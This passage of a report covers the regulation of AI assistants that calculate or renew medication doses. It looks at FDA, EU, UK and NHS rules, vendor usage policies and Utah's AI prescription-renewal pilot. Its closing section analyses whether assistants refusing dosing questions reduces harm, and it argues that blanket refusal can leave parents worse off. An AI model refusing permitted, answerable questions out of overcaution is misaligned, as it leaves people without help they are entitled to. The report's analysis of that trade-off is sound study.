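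An older case gives some reason for caution. According to an FDA record republished by Innolitics, the agency reviewed a weight-based dose calculator as a device, with an earlier dose converter as its precedent. The calculator used simple equations, and its maker submitted only bench tests. The FDA placed it in a category for calculators of normal lung function. The record's number dates it to 2014, before the exemption existed, so the FDA might well treat the same calculator differently today.

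Language models can qualify for the exemption. In FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), a public briefing held in March, an official explained that a language model may meet the fourth criterion if it lets a clinician review the basis for its recommendations. To support that review, the FDA recommends identifying the inputs, describing the method and its validation, and showing missing or unexpected values. The agency has no specific recommendations on how to test whether clinicians can carry out the review. This is a weakness for dosing, because nurses in simulations often missed weight-based errors even when their job was to look for them.

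### General-purpose chatbots in the United States

A general-purpose chatbot can give a parent the same advice that would make a dedicated app a medical device. Whether the chatbot also counts as a device depends mainly on what its maker intends and promotes it for. The FDA does not regulate general-purpose products, but the examples it gives are products such as email platforms and note-taking apps. According to the FDA's *Device Software Functions Including Mobile Medical Applications*, the agency last updated this policy in 2022, before ChatGPT appeared.

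In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI. According to Covington, it rates risk by how far the software directs or takes an action and by how much harm a wrong output could do. A general explanation of paracetamol would rank low on both. A calculated insulin dose would rank much higher, and software that prescribes insulin without a doctor would be near the top. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that products for patients may need stronger controls, because people without medical training are less likely to recognise an error.

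FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* leaves open which generative AI functions count as devices. It doesn't change the law, and the agency states on its web page that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance. In autumn 2026, MedTech Dive reported that no medical device on the US market used generative AI in a regulated way.

In the paper, the FDA asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product's release in return for closer monitoring afterwards, according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). This would matter a great deal for dosing because monitoring can reveal errors that no test covered, but only after patients have been exposed to them. FDA Law Blog's *Regulating a Moving Target* adds that the monitoring proposals may require new legal powers.

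### European and British rules

The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 also defines a device by its intended purpose, so general-purpose software does not become one merely because a hospital uses it. EU guidance counts software that calculates a particular patient's chemotherapy dose as a device. Unlike US law, the regulation has no exemption for advice that a clinician can check. Software that informs treatment decisions is normally at least class IIa, so an outside body must assess it. The class is higher if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death, which could easily be the case for insulin.

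The EU's AI Act adds duties for AI products that need such an outside assessment. Their makers must build in automatic logging, state the product's accuracy and design it so that people can oversee it, with attention to automation bias. These duties don't yet apply to medical devices. The Act originally set them to start in August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until August 2028 at the latest. Separate duties cover general-purpose models. These are mainly about documentation, and none sets a standard for doses.

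In the UK, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices. Its guidance lists apps that calculate a user's dose as an example of software likely to be a device. British device law still follows older EU rules, which put much software in the lowest risk class, whose makers declare their own compliance. Since June 2025, makers have had stricter duties to monitor their devices and report serious incidents.

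England's National Health Service (NHS) has two more standards, which can apply even when software isn't a medical device. DCB0129 covers the maker of a health IT system and DCB0160 covers the organisation that uses it. Both the maker and the user must have a clinical safety officer, keep a log of hazards and make a written case that the remaining risk is acceptable. A dosing assistant's log could include "weight in pounds read as kilograms", with the possible effect (2.2 times the intended dose), the control (an age-based limit) and the test that showed the control works. DCB0160 also requires a hospital using the assistant to consider local causes, such as a ward scale that still displays pounds.

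These standards don't protect a parent who asks a public chatbot at home, because no NHS organisation has deployed it.

### What the companies promise

OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies prohibit using its services to provide tailored medical advice without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. When the company launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, it said the product was meant to support medical care, not for diagnosis or treatment. Under Anthropic's usage policy, businesses that use Claude to give consumers healthcare advice must have a qualified professional review the advice first. Google's terms for developers who build on Gemini prohibit use in clinical practice and any use that needs clearance from a medical device regulator.

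Companies often revise their usage terms. These restrict who may use a model and for what, so they don't cover practical details about doses, such as whether the assistant uses a calculator, which limits it applies or how often it gets doses wrong. The nearest thing to a published error rate is Anthropic's scores on MedCalc-Bench, which has only 40 dosage cases. Stating that a product isn't for treatment also helps keep it outside medical device law, whatever users ask it.

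### Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals

Utah has gone furthest in letting AI act on prescriptions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (January 2026) describes the state's programme with Doctronic, a health technology company, as the first in the US to let an AI system legally take part in renewal decisions. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal laws don't technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but that Utah waived its requirements and the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene.

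Several terms of the pilot limit the risk:

- The system can renew 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, according to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026).
- It can only renew a medicine that a licensed professional has already prescribed, for 30, 60 or 90 days, as TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* explains.
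- It excludes high-risk medicines, verifies the patient's identity, checks for reasons not to renew and passes uncertain cases to clinicians, according to Medical Economics' *Utah lets AI refill chronic prescriptions in state-backed pilot program* (2026).
- Physicians review its output for the first 250 patients.

If the physicians found no harmful error in 250 patients, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%. Reviewing 250 patients is a reasonable first check, but showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 would require 3,000 cases.

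In May, Utah published results from the first five months of its pilot of Doctronic's AI prescription refill system. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. This means that in about six or seven of every 100 cases, the system recommended a renewal that the physicians disagreed with. The sample was small, the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and the state has since begun an independent review.

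A disagreement isn't necessarily a dangerous error, since a physician might want a blood test first. The results also provide little evidence about calculation errors, because a renewal normally repeats the existing dose. Outdated information is the more relevant risk: if a specialist halved a patient's dose last month, an assistant with only the old prescription could renew it at twice the right dose.

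In May, Utah considered whether to require that the AI have access to the patient's health record, which could prevent some of these errors. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) compares the advantages of such access with the information that clinicians normally have when they renew prescriptions. That comparison is fair for judging whether the AI is worse than current practice, but less useful for deciding how safe the system could be, because software can check every patient's record with little extra work. The English study of medication reviews suggests that access wouldn't be enough, since the model in that study mistook old and current prescriptions for duplicates.

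The pilot has divided Utah's medical authorities and hospitals. Medical Economics' *Can AI safely renew your patients' prescriptions?* (2026) reports that clinicians responsible for medical licensing felt blindsided by it. By July the medical board wanted it halted (Constantin, 2026, *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board*). The state expanded its experiment anyway. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists pilots with three more companies (Legion, Nolla and August AI) by October and notes that the health systems Intermountain and University of Utah Health had signed on.

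### Logging, audits and incident reports

To find out why a dose was wrong, an investigator needs a log of the question as the user typed it, each extracted value with its unit and date, the versions of the model and the calculator, the result, any limit that blocked it, and the words the user saw. These logs contain health data, so the operator has to restrict who can read them and how long it keeps them.

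Regular audits can detect a sudden drop in accuracy. If pharmacists recalculate 300 randomly chosen answers a month and the error rate has risen to 1%, they have a 95% chance of finding at least one error. If the rate is 0.1%, they will find none in about three months out of four. A month without errors is therefore weak evidence of a low rate, and finding serious errors requires a more targeted search, such as reviewing every dose close to a limit.

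Information about how much medicine a patient took has to come from patients, clinicians and poison centres, because a log can't show it. An assistant should therefore make it easy to report a wrong dose and attach the conversation. In the United States, makers of medical devices have to report certain incidents to the FDA. Makers of chatbots that aren't devices don't have this duty, although anyone can voluntarily report an error to ISMP.

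Responsibility is harder to assign when one company supplies the model, another builds the assistant and a hospital connects it to patient records. According to Covington, the approach in the FDA's discussion paper would require the maker of the finished device to evaluate it, even if another company supplied the model. The model's developer could voluntarily file information about the model with the agency, which device makers could then cite.

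The paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing hospitals and doctors want technology companies to be responsible for safety and performance because the companies are best placed to evaluate their tools. Business groups worry more about overregulation. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two risk scales but warns that poorly calibrated rules could delay patients' access and discourage investment.

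The hospitals' argument is strong for errors that only the developer could have found, such as a wrong conversion factor in a calculator, but weaker for errors with a local cause. A developer can't know that one ward records weights in pounds, or that a pharmacy has changed the strength of a drug it stocks. The two NHS standards divide the work roughly this way, which seems more sensible than making either side responsible for everything.

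### Should assistants refuse dosing questions?

An assistant that refuses every dosing question can't give a wrong dose, which is a strong argument for refusing with some medicines. In the anaesthetics test, Gemini's referrals to a specialist were safer than most of the doses the assistants gave. A clinician about to inject a local anaesthetic also has colleagues and reference books nearby.

A parent at two in the morning may have neither. If the assistant refuses to answer, some parents will read the packet or call an advice line, while others will guess, ask another chatbot or search a forum.

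Refusing reduces errors only if

a > q × g + (1 − q) × s

where a is the assistant's error rate, q is the share of people who guess after a refusal, g is the error rate of those guesses, and s is the error rate of people who find a better source. Suppose 30% guess and get 10% of doses wrong, and the other 70% get 1% wrong. The average after a refusal is 3.7%. An assistant with a 1% error rate would then do better by answering, and one with a 5% error rate should refuse. These figures are invented, and no published study seems to have followed people after a chatbot refused to give a dose. The formula also treats all errors alike, although a wrong insulin dose is far more dangerous than a slightly low dose of paracetamol.

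The assistant also has options besides giving a dose or refusing. For an over-the-counter medicine, it can ask for the missing details, calculate the dose and show the label's limits. For insulin or methotrexate, it can explain the existing prescription and refer the person to a pharmacist or the prescriber without suggesting a new dose. If someone has already taken too much, it should immediately give a poison centre's phone number.

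US medical device law may push companies towards a less helpful compromise. General information about a medicine carries little legal risk, whereas calculating a dose for a particular child could make the software a medical device. A cautious company might therefore state only that the usual dose is 15 mg/kg, leaving the parent to calculate the dose, including converting 22 lb to kilograms and milligrams to millilitres. A mistake in these conversions can double the dose or multiply it by ten.
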